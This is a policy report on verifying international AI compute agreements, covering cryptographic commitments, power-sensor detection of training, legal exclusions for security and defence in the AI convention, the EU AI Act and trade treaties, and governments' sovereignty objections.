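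Declaring a site gives away less if rivals already know about it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so declaring the site in the worked example would reveal little about its location. A declaration would reveal more about small or hidden military sites, which other governments cannot find on their own. States therefore have the most reason to omit the sites whose declaration would add most to a treaty.

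### Checks that reveal only an answer

Advocates of declarations reply that a state could prove what it did without showing its data. The method relies on a cryptographic commitment, or hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Someone who has only the string cannot work out the file's contents, but anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the string to check whether the file has changed.

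Harack and colleagues describe how a treaty could use cryptographic commitments. Equipment at the laboratory's site produces commitments to the code, data and results as the model trains. The laboratory keeps the files and gives the inspectors only the commitments. The inspectors later choose some of these at random, and the laboratory sends the matching files, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results. In the worked example, the inspectors might learn that the run stayed below a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP without seeing the model or any of its code.

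Random selection keeps the work manageable. If a laboratory falsified one record in a thousand, a random check of 3,200 records would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false one, according to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The sample does not need to be larger for a laboratory that holds more records.

Two kinds of equipment can produce the commitments. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while the chip works on it and can prove which program ran. Harack and colleagues instead propose putting separate devices on the network cables, so that neither side has to trust the inside of an AI chip. Cankaya and colleagues have designed such a device. It would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre and remove spare fields in the traffic that could carry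 hidden messages. The laboratory would receive a copy of every signal sent to the inspectors, so it could confirm that the inspectors were receiving only hashes.

This answers the objection about trade secrets fairly well, but it answers the other objections much less well. The device reads traffic at the edge of the site, so it makes the results of secret work harder to bring out but does not stop the work. A military laboratory that used its model inside the same building would have less need to send anything out. Inspectors would also have to watch the building for other connections, so they would need to know where it is.

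Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors would examine before the military moved them to undisclosed locations. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 12-metre container would hold about 100 H100-equivalents, so the laboratory in the example would need 200 containers. Containers might suit an army with a few hundred chips, but they would be awkward for training a large model.

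### What researchers have built and tested

| Check | State of development |
|---|---|
| Satellite search for large sites | Tested; unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Power sensor on a chip | Tested on a single chip |
| Power readings for a whole data centre | Tested on simulated data |
| Confidential computing | On sale, but its resistance to the most skilled attackers needs more study |
| Hashing of network traffic | Design with a cost estimate |
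| Neutral data centre | Proposal |
| New security features inside chips | Proposals, years from wide use |

The power sensors have advanced the most. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current while the chip trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 jobs unrelated to AI. From five seconds of current readings, their software could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. This addresses the 180-day case in the worked example, where the laboratory says its chips have stopped training.

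The researchers also tested four ways of disguising training. The software caught three of them at least 99% of the time, without having seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, and adding a rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even if the software missed them, a run that normally takes 90 days would take roughly four to ten months.

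Such software may still miss a disguise that nobody anticipated. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. In a test on an H200, this method caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the monitor may classify training as normal. Kimpson found that testing the monitor on known training exposes some faulty recordings but not all. Inspectors would therefore need control of the chip during the recording, as well as a sensor that the operator cannot touch. A defence ministry might find inspectors' control of the chip harder to accept than the sensor.

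Fitting a sensor to every chip in a large data centre would be laborious. An alternative is to measure the power supplied to the whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a method for this, but tests it on simulated power data because real measurements were not available. The method has not yet been shown to work in real data centres, which run many jobs at once.

The privacy-preserving system is less advanced. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave others to work out how to confirm a result by repeating the computation, which is difficult because AI chips do not always give exactly the same output twice. Harack and colleagues think that, with a focused effort, states could design and install equipment outside the chips within months. New features inside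 the chips would take several years to spread, and rivals would struggle to confirm that the features had no hidden purpose.

The largest remaining gap may be that the sensors haven't been tested at scale, since both experiments used one chip and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. If each of the 20,000 chips in the worked example had its own monitor with Kimpson's false-alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 2,300 false alarms an hour. A large training run would set off thousands of monitors at the same time, so software could look for patterns across chips, but neither experiment tested this.

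## Exceptions for security, defence, research and confidential information

Sensors and registers can only be used to check sites that an agreement covers, and existing agreements leave out much of what governments most want to keep secret. A scope exclusion places an activity outside an agreement, so a state need not mention it. An information exception lets a state withhold certain facts about a covered activity. A confidentiality rule limits who may see information, but the state must still hand it over.

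Suppose France joined an agreement on military computing. If the agreement had a scope exclusion for classified machines, France's declaration would omit Asgard, which is classified. If it had an information exception instead, France might list Asgard but leave out its capacity. If it had only a confidentiality rule, France would have to report the capacity, though perhaps only to a few officials.

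### What the Council of Europe convention leaves out

Article 3 of the AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature contains exclusions for national security, unreleased research and defence. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, though a government may choose to apply it to its intelligence agencies. The words "related to" are broad, because a party has to show only that a system has some connection with national security, not that leaving it out is necessary. These activities must still comply with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions.

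The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes the exclusion more narrowly, as applying only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. The convention still covers a dual-use system to the extent that a government intends to use it for something other than national security. It also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. The exclusion applies in the same way to private contractors and state laboratories, because it does not depend on who does the work.

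Article 3(4) excludes all matters relating to national defence from the convention, with no condition about human rights. According to the explanatory report, the drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. Neither text defines "national defence". A government could plausibly apply the phrase to a model that schedules surgery in a military hospital, although the same model in a civilian hospital would be covered by the convention.

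Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Babická and Giacomin object that the convention does not explain how to recognise such tests, and point out that an earlier version covered design and development. Once a system is released, the convention in principle also covers its development, but a laboratory that kept no records of its training data cannot produce them afterwards. The convention does not define "available for use", so a government might describe even a year-long trial of a model by 40 ministry officials as research.

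Parties cannot add exclusions of their own, because the convention forbids all reservations except the one for federal states. But their periodic reports only have to describe what they have done under Article 3(1), so a party need not disclose that it has used an exclusion. Another government could not tell from the report whether a country's intelligence services have no AI or the country left it out.

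### How the security clause became wider

A draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December of that year contained competing versions of the security clause.

| Version | Interests protected | Link to those interests | Does the party decide for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, option A | "Essential" national security interests | AI that serves "to protect" them | Not stated |
| Draft, option B | National security interests | Measures "necessary" to protect them | Yes: measures that "it determines" are necessary |
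| Draft, option C | "Essential" national security interests | Activities "necessary" to protect them | Not stated |
| Final Article 3(2) | National security interests | Activities "related to" their protection | Not stated |

The final text drops "essential" and "necessary", so the exception covers more than it would have under options A and C. The text also leaves out "it determines", which would have given a government a strong argument that its decision was final. Another party can therefore argue that, for example, a system for detecting benefit fraud has nothing to do with national security, but it can make this argument only to the other parties, not to a court.

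### Exclusions in the EU AI Act and at the UN

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. As with the convention, the exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who owns it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* sets out the clause and the recitals that explain it.

The exclusion grew during the negotiations. In the European Commission's 2021 proposal, it covered only "military purposes". ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, complained that neither the proposal nor the treaty provisions it cited defined the phrase. The final Act still does not define it, and extends the exclusion to defence and national security.

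The word "exclusively" narrows the clause. Under recital 24, a system that a provider markets for both an excluded purpose and a civilian one falls within the Act. If a military system is used for civilian or police work, even temporarily, whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies. The Act does not regulate an intelligence agency's use of a covered system for the agency's own purposes. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports an argument by Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. This is true of the articles, though not of the recital, which helps courts interpret the Act but cannot create a duty by itself.

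The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* quote the EU Court of Justice's definition of national security, which centres on the essential functions of the state and threats that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify as national security. The Act still applies to police forces, Europol and the EU border agency Frontex. A company that sells face recognition to both police and intelligence services must therefore make the product comply with the Act.

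In practice, national and public security overlap. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the EU Court of Justice distinguishes them partly by time. It treats threats to national security as serious and either present or foreseeable, and threats to public security as general and permanent. A developer can hardly apply this test when it puts a product on the market. Vogiatzoglou also argues that the AI Act's exclusion conflicts with the court's 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*, which limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity, while the Act extends it to private companies. A future judgment could restore the narrower rule, but until then the Commission and national authorities will decide how strictly to apply the exclusion.

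The Act's military exclusion also has a drafting gap, because it mentions only AI systems, while the research exclusions mention both systems and models. Read literally, the military exclusion might not cover a general-purpose model that a laboratory sold only to defence ministries. A government would probably reply that a separate sentence of the same article bars the Act from affecting its powers over national security.

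The Act has two research exclusions. One covers systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research, and the other covers research, testing and development before release. The Act still applies to tests in real-world conditions. The Commission's example is a city that tests face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival. The exclusion for work before release is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission about a very large model, because that duty can arise during training. The wording discussed here is from the 2024 Act, which the EU amended in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to simplify its implementation.

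The UN has a simpler exclusion. General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, limits both to the non-military domain. This excludes armed forces but leaves the position of intelligence agencies unclear, because many are civilian bodies. The Panel could probably discuss published research on a civilian agency's use of AI for surveillance, but governments could object that this goes against the purpose of the limit, if not its wording.

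### Clauses that let a state withhold information

Trade agreements usually cover a whole programme but let the government withhold particular facts. The oldest clause of this kind still in wide use is Article XXI(a) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 agreement that now forms part of the WTO's rules. It lets a member withhold information if "it considers" that disclosure would be contrary to its essential security interests. The United States relied on this clause in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls, to avoid naming the goods it thought most strategic.

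It is less clear whether Article XXI(a) applies to AI subsidies. The WTO's subsidies agreement, which requires the notifications, has no security clause, and lawyers disagree about whether the GATT's clause extends to it. In 1982 GATT members decided that they should tell each other as fully as possible about trade measures they took for security reasons. But the decision was subject to Article XXI(a), so a government could still withhold any explanation it considered too sensitive.

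Article 346(1)(a) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, has nearly the same wording. A member state does not have to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The clause applies across EU law, so a government could invoke it even for a system that the AI Act covers.

The CPTPP's security clause, Article 29.2, replaces "considers" with "determines" and adds that a member need not "allow access" to the information. A request about the revenue or state aid of an AI company therefore remains valid, but the government that owns it can leave out, for example, what its defence ministry paid. Under Article 29.7, a member may also withhold information if disclosure would break its own law, impede law enforcement, be contrary to the public interest or harm the legitimate commercial interests of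 a particular enterprise, "public or private", which expressly includes state-owned developers. A government that did not want to rely on national security could call a company's computing costs commercially sensitive.

Confidentiality rules address the same worries but keep the duty to report. Article 78 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, that they obtain in their work. A provider cannot use this rule to refuse the AI Office's request for technical documentation. The confidentiality rules in the CPTPP and the Chemical Weapons Convention work the same way.

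Governments have some reason to prefer withholding information, because confidential files can leak. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. An office that held technical details of every large model would attract similar attempts.

### Who decides whether an exception applies

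An exception is self-judging if the state invoking it decides, wholly or in part, whether its conditions are met. Words such as "considers" usually indicate this. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice contrasted the GATT, which uses that word, with a treaty that protected only measures "necessary" for security. The court held that necessity under the treaty was not solely for the government to judge.

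The International Court of Justice dealt with withheld documents in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). Djibouti had asked for the file of a French investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died in Djibouti in 1995. A treaty between the two countries let either refuse such a request if it considered that complying was likely to harm its security or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained papers from the intelligence services.

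According to the court, France had very wide discretion but had to use it in good faith, as treaty law requires of every party. Djibouti asked why France had not removed the secret papers and sent the rest, but the court accepted the judge's explanation that intelligence material ran through the whole file. The treaty also required a state to give reasons for a refusal, and the court found that France had broken this duty because its letter to Djibouti gave none. That finding was Djibouti's only remedy, and it received no documents. An AI agreement could include a similar duty to explain refusals, which a court could enforce without questioning the government's judgment about its security.

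The WTO panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) reviewed a security claim more closely. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods in transit across its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. It invoked Article XXI(b), which allows a member to take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Russia argued that the panel could not review its decision, and the United States, a third party in the case, also argued that such decisions were for each government alone.

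The panel disagreed, holding that it could determine for itself whether an emergency existed. A member may generally define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its action must be at least plausibly connected to those interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency.

Later panels have used this approach to reject some claims. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's conflict with Qatar could explain why it prevented a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but saw no plausible connection between the conflict and the Saudi failure to prosecute a pirate service that copied the broadcaster's programmes. In December 2022 panels found that the United States could not justify its steel and aluminium tariffs, or its labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong, because neither situation was a serious enough emergency.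 The United States maintains that no panel may review such decisions. It appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which since December 2019 has had too few members to hear appeals, so the rulings have no binding effect.

The International Court of Justice also rejected an American security defence in *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023). The treaty in that case exempted measures that were "necessary", without the words "it considers", and the court found that the United States had not shown that its order blocking Iranian property was necessary.

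These WTO rulings concern trade restrictions, not refusals to supply information. Article XXI(a) has no list of circumstances like the one in Article XXI(b), so a panel would have little to examine beyond good faith and perhaps plausibility. It would also struggle to judge the danger of disclosing a document it had not seen. The UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia faced this problem in 1997, when Croatia refused to hand over military records. Its appeals judges held that a state could not simply withhold them, but suggested that a single judge could read the most sensitive ones in private, without the other parties present.

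The EU's Court of Justice is stricter than the WTO panels about almost identical wording. Governments in the EU find it harder to use an information exception when confidentiality rules can protect the information. In 2009 the court ruled against Finland and five other countries that had imported military equipment without paying EU customs duties and refused to give the Commission the figures. It held that a government must prove it needs the exception, and that the customs officials who would handle the data were already bound by confidentiality. In 2018 it rejected Austria's claim that only one company could safely print its passports, because Austria could have imposed secrecy on other bidders too.

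| Clause | Wording | Who could review a state's claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI convention, Article 3(2) | "related to the protection of its national security interests" | Other parties, in negotiations or the Conference |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes | Regulators and the EU's Court of Justice |
| GATT, Article XXI(a) | "it considers" | A WTO panel, probably only for good faith and plausibility |
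| EU founding treaty, Article 346(1)(a) | "it considers" | The EU's Court of Justice, which demands proof |
| CPTPP, Article 29.2 | "it determines" | A CPTPP panel, though the extent of its review is uncertain |

Negotiators can decide in advance whether a dispute panel may review a government's use of a security exception. Under the US trade agreement with South Korea, a panel must find that the exception applies whenever a government invokes it. An AI treaty with that provision would let any party withhold any information without giving a reason that another state could test.

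### Secrecy laws in the United States and China

Even where a treaty has no exception, an official who discloses a secret may commit a crime under domestic law. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 allows officials to classify information, including on scientific and technological matters, if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They may not classify information to hide violations of law or avoid embarrassment, and they may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. The government can decide to share classified information with another state, so the order is more of a procedure than an absolute bar. A separate statute makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' trade secrets unless another law authorises it, which would matter if a treaty required details of a private laboratory's model.

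The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the President to deny any request to inspect a facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security. Congress added this exception even though the Convention has no clause that lets a state refuse an inspection for security reasons. The same law requires companies to report, and lets the government send their confidential data to the OPCW. An AI treaty would need legislation with similar powers, and Congress could attach a similar presidential veto.

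China's Law on Guarding State Secrets covers defence, diplomacy, economic and social development, and science and technology. In 2024 China revised the law to add rules on "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. Officials at a state laboratory could face a penalty for disclosing figures that an American laboratory would publish. The 2021 Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. If the EU's AI Office demanded training records from a Chinese developer, the company might argue that this law required it to get Beijing's approval first.

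Governments can make concessions on such laws when refusing would harm them enough. For more than a decade, China cited secrecy to block American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by December the American audit regulator reported full access to the firms it selected.

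Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. China is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States is not, but it generally accepts the rule as customary law. If a president used the 1998 law to block an inspection that the chemical treaty required, the refusal would be legal in the United States but would breach the treaty. The AI convention's explanatory report likewise stresses that references to domestic law do not exempt a party from its international obligations.

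But Article 27 only determines who is in breach. It does not authorise an official to release the document, and a domestic court may still punish an official who does. Negotiators can also write an exception for secrecy laws into the treaty itself. For example, CPTPP Article 29.7 does not require a member to disclose information if doing so would be contrary to its law. A member that cites its secrecy law is therefore relying on the treaty, and Article 27 does not help the state that requested the information. China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021. If it joined on the present terms, its broad secrecy laws would limit what others could learn about its state-owned AI companies.

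### One model for hospitals and an intelligence agency

Suppose a state laboratory in an EU country trains a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It adapts one copy to summarise patient records and supplies it to hospitals across the EU. An intelligence agency trains another copy on intercepted messages, using a further 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The table assumes that the AI convention is in force and that the EU is a party.

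| Part of the project | AI convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Work before release | Excluded, unless tests could interfere with rights | Excluded, except for tests in real-world conditions |
| Shared model | Covered as far as its purpose is civilian | Covered once the laboratory puts it on the market |
| Hospital version | Covered | Covered |
| Agency's version and its use | The state need not apply the convention | Excluded if the purpose is exclusively national security |

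The AI Office could ask for the technical documentation of the shared model, including its data sources and training compute. It would then know about roughly 96% of the computing used to make the agency's version, but nothing about what the agency added. Other governments would learn much less, because a periodic report under the convention need not mention the laboratory or the agency.

The result changes if the laboratory mixes the intercepted messages into the training data from the start. The AI Act still applies because the shared model is still on the civilian market, but honest documentation would now have to refer to secret data. The government could invoke Article 346(1)(a) to withhold that part. It would have to explain why the AI Office's confidentiality rules were not enough, and the Court of Justice might not accept this. The government could also argue, as France did about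 the Borrel file, that it cannot separate the secret material from the rest. A laboratory that wants to avoid disclosure therefore has an incentive to mix its data. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring civilian developers to keep security work separate where possible.

If the agency had commissioned the model only for its own use, the AI Act would not have covered it at first. Once hospitals began to use it, even briefly, they would have had to ensure that it complied. By then, the people who knew how the agency had collected the data might have been under orders not to discuss it.

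Trade rules leave a different gap. If the country belonged to the CPTPP instead of the EU and the laboratory were a commercial state-owned enterprise, another member could ask what assistance the laboratory received. The government could report the health ministry's payments and withhold the intelligence agency's. Chapter 17 normally requires a government to explain why it left out a relevant point, but the security clause overrides that duty as well. The other member might therefore mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

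### The argument over blanket exclusions

Civil society organisations accept that governments need some secrets, but object to leaving whole fields outside the rules. *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, a position paper from CINGO, the conference of non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, compares the AI convention with the European Convention on Human Rights. The human rights convention allows states to restrict certain rights for national security, but only by law and only as far as necessary. CINGO wanted the AI convention either to follow this approach or not to mention national security at all. It also warned that countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan could join the AI convention without being bound by the human rights convention.

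Francesca Fanucci of ECNL also objects that the convention's many caveats make its enforceability doubtful, according to SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that once military technology reaches civilians, regulators cannot fully examine how developers collected data or trained the models. Besliu adds that no EU institution tracks AI systems from the European Defence Fund after a project ends, although some of the companies involved also develop civilian products.

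Governments defend the exclusions mainly on grounds of legal competence. Recital 24 of the AI Act cites the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state, and the particular operational needs of security agencies. It also states that public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that military AI already has to meet procurement, certification and operational standards. The exclusions may also have encouraged countries with large intelligence services, including the United States and the United Kingdom, to sign the convention, but neither of these two has ratified it.

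The governments' case is stronger on conduct than on disclosure. An intelligence agency outside the AI convention must still respect human rights law. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required independent approval and supervision of bulk interception. Military procurement standards may also make a system safer. But neither provides other governments with a report on the AI that an agency or army has built. A narrow information exception could protect sensitive details while still requiring a state to acknowledge that a programme exists, unless its existence is itself secret.

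The Conference of the Parties could ask each party to state in its report whether it had used the national security exclusion, without describing the systems. The EU's position would make this difficult to adopt. In its decision approving the convention, the Council of the EU told the Commission not to discuss AI related to national security, or take any position on it, at the Conference. The EU also intends to seek 27 votes there, one for each member state, which would make it the largest bloc.

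## Sovereignty objections and their effect

Some governments object to transparency agreements altogether, often citing sovereignty. The word covers at least four complaints: an outside body has no authority over a state's programme, disclosure helps spies and enemies, disclosure preserves the lead of whoever is ahead, and the burden falls unequally. Negotiators need to know which complaint they are answering, because a promise of confidentiality may satisfy a government that fears spies but not one that rejects the inspecting body on principle.

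### Authority over a national programme

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in Axios, 2025). He repeated the objection in New Delhi five months later. He argued that AI governance must be local, and that governments that put their own people first need not join efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

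On that reasoning, almost no agreement is acceptable, because any agreement with binding force sacrifices sovereignty and any other is only symbolic. American practice is more flexible. The United States sent working-level officials to the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, although Kratsios had accused it of maintaining an atmosphere of fear. In June, the United States had signed a joint statement on AI with 34 other countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. It also expects to exchange model-testing methods with China. The US government is evidently willing to share some information with governments it chooses, on terms it can change.

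Domestic policy limits what the United States could promise. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, without creating mandatory licensing. If a treaty required full details of private laboratories' models, Washington would probably need new legal powers to collect them, though it would not need such powers for its own military programme.

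Other governments object to different bodies.

| Government | What it objects to | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Global governance by international bodies | Statements among partners; talks with China |
| China | Solutions that one country or company designs alone | The UN as the main channel; its own AI organisation; talks with the United States |
| Russia | AI debates in the Security Council; the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits | The UN Dialogue and Panel; existing arms-control groups |
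| European Union | Discussion of national security AI under the Council of Europe convention | The convention's rules for public bodies and companies |

Russia's delegate explained his country's objections in the Security Council debate recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He argued that Western states were overrepresented in the Council and that the summits had excluded most developing countries. He wanted the UN's new AI bodies to respect state sovereignty, and he wanted AI developers to comply with national laws. Russia has a veto in the Security Council, so it was not simply trying to avoid being overruled there.

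China has used the word "sovereignty" mostly about foreign companies. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative asks those who supply AI abroad to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. This would not prevent a government from reporting on its own laboratories, although officials could stretch the principle to refuse inspectors. In September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson called for "true multilateralism" and a framework based on broad consensus (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). A demand for consensus protects China's freedom about as well as an outright refusal, because China can withhold its agreement.

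The central authority that Kratsios rejects hardly exists. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still decide the agenda, negotiate the texts and carry them out, even where companies and civil society take part. The objection applies much more to the treaty body that Scher and colleagues call for, although smaller countries would have more reason to complain about that body than the United States or China would.

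### The Wimbledon judgment

Germany argued before an international court that it could not have signed away part of its sovereignty. In March 1921 it had refused to let the British steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal. The ship was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores to the Polish naval base at Danzig, and Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it. The *Wimbledon* waited for days, then sailed through the Danish straits instead.

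In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), Germany argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that its rights as a neutral were an essential part of its sovereignty and that it could not renounce them in advance. The Court disagreed. It accepted that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". Germany lost by nine votes to three and had to pay about 140,000 francs.

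If a state promises to declare its military computing sites, it cannot later argue that sovereignty prevented it from making the promise. This principle helps much less before a state signs. Refusing a treaty is also an exercise of sovereignty, and no court can order the United States to join one.

The Court also said little about pressure. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of invasion, but the Court still held it to its promise about the canal. A small country that had to accept inspections to buy American or Chinese chips might doubt that its consent was free. Modern law invalidates treaties obtained by threatening force, but generally not those obtained through economic pressure.

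The canal clause required one defined act, letting ships through. An AI treaty might instead authorise an official to lower a computing threshold or demand new kinds of data years later. A parliament could reasonably accept a fixed list of disclosures but refuse to give an international body that open-ended power. Negotiators can reduce the difficulty by requiring each member to agree to any new duty, though this makes revision slower.

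Unclear wording can also weaken a commitment. The Permanent Court of International Justice said that a clause limiting sovereignty should be read narrowly if its meaning is in doubt, though not in a way that contradicts its plain terms. Under that approach, a duty to publish "appropriate information" would require very little. The International Court of Justice moved away from this approach in 2009, in a case about Costa Rica's right to navigate a Nicaraguan river, and held that such clauses should not automatically be read narrowly. Governments can still dispute vague words under either approach, so a treaty intended to obtain chip counts should explicitly require them.

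### Disclosure as a source of intelligence

Governments that fear espionage can cite a real precedent. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Many of the inspectors were on loan from national governments. Iraq had complained about spies for years, and the complaint was accurate, but Iraq made it partly to obstruct inspectors who were also uncovering real weapons programmes.

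The UN replaced that inspectorate in December 1999 with one whose inspectors were UN employees. This made divided loyalty less likely, but an employee can still pass secrets to a government, and outsiders can still break into an inspectorate's computers.

The sovereignty objection to AI transparency appears mostly in security documents. The French defence ministry text calls for complete protection of military AI. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs officials to help developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal staff. Neither document discusses a disclosure treaty, but a government that follows this advice will find it hard to share the protected material with foreigners.

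Privacy-preserving checks would answer part of the objection, but they would not hide a site's existence or address. If rivals have not already found the site, the defence ministry has a strong case for objecting, however the inspectorate is staffed.

### Freezing the lead

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The heads of xAI and OpenAI, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, agreed. Two days later China's foreign ministry replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). The ministry did not mention sovereignty or disclosure.

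The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, was more explicit, accusing Amodei in an editorial of trying to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The editorial is not official policy, but Chinese negotiators would probably raise the same suspicion about any treaty that limited training.

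President Trump feared that openness would erode the American lead, which the *Global Times* had feared rules would preserve. After his September summit with President Xi, Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Both fears can be reasonable, because they concern different measures. Suppose the leading country has trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and its rival's best model took 10²⁶. A treaty that capped new training at 10²⁶ FLOP but let countries keep existing models would leave the leader with a model its rival could not lawfully match. If the treaty only required both countries to report their training runs, the rival could still catch up. If the leader also had to hand over its training methods, the rival might catch up much faster.

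A report on quantities, such as chips or training compute, therefore avoids most of this objection. It can still embarrass a country that is further behind than others think. Such a government may prefer secrecy to hide this weakness, but is unlikely to give that as its reason.

### Unequal burdens and AI sovereignty

Developing countries often complain about inequality in AI, but their complaint is mainly about access. In the Security Council debate, Algeria's foreign minister said Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. He named sovereignty as his first concern, meaning mainly states' territorial integrity and control over their data. Pakistan's defence minister warned against technological monopolies.

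Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for more disclosure through a global mapping of how armed forces and security bodies use AI. The request makes sense for a country with few large computers, which would have little to declare and could learn a good deal about other countries.

A duty to report would still take up a larger share of staff time at a small ministry than at the Pentagon. Limited staff capacity partly explains the low rate of subsidy notifications at the WTO. A computing threshold helps, because it exempts countries without large clusters and puts most of the work on the United States and China. Common forms and paid assistance could help the other countries that have to report.

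Objections to unequal rights under a treaty are harder to resolve than objections to unequal reporting requirements. India refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons. In 1998, the year of India's second round of nuclear tests, the prime minister's adviser Jaswant Singh called this "nuclear apartheid". India has never joined, and it still keeps its military nuclear sites outside international inspection. It would probably also reject an AI treaty that opened Indian laboratories to inspection but exempted American and Chinese military ones.

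Governments that pursue "AI sovereignty" usually want control over the technology they depend on. France presented sovereignty at the New Delhi summit as independence from concentrated technological power, and President Macron praised India's "deliberate sovereign choice" to build small language models that run on phones, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. For Kratsios, real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available, preferably American. He promised that buyers could keep sensitive data within their borders under cryptographic protection.

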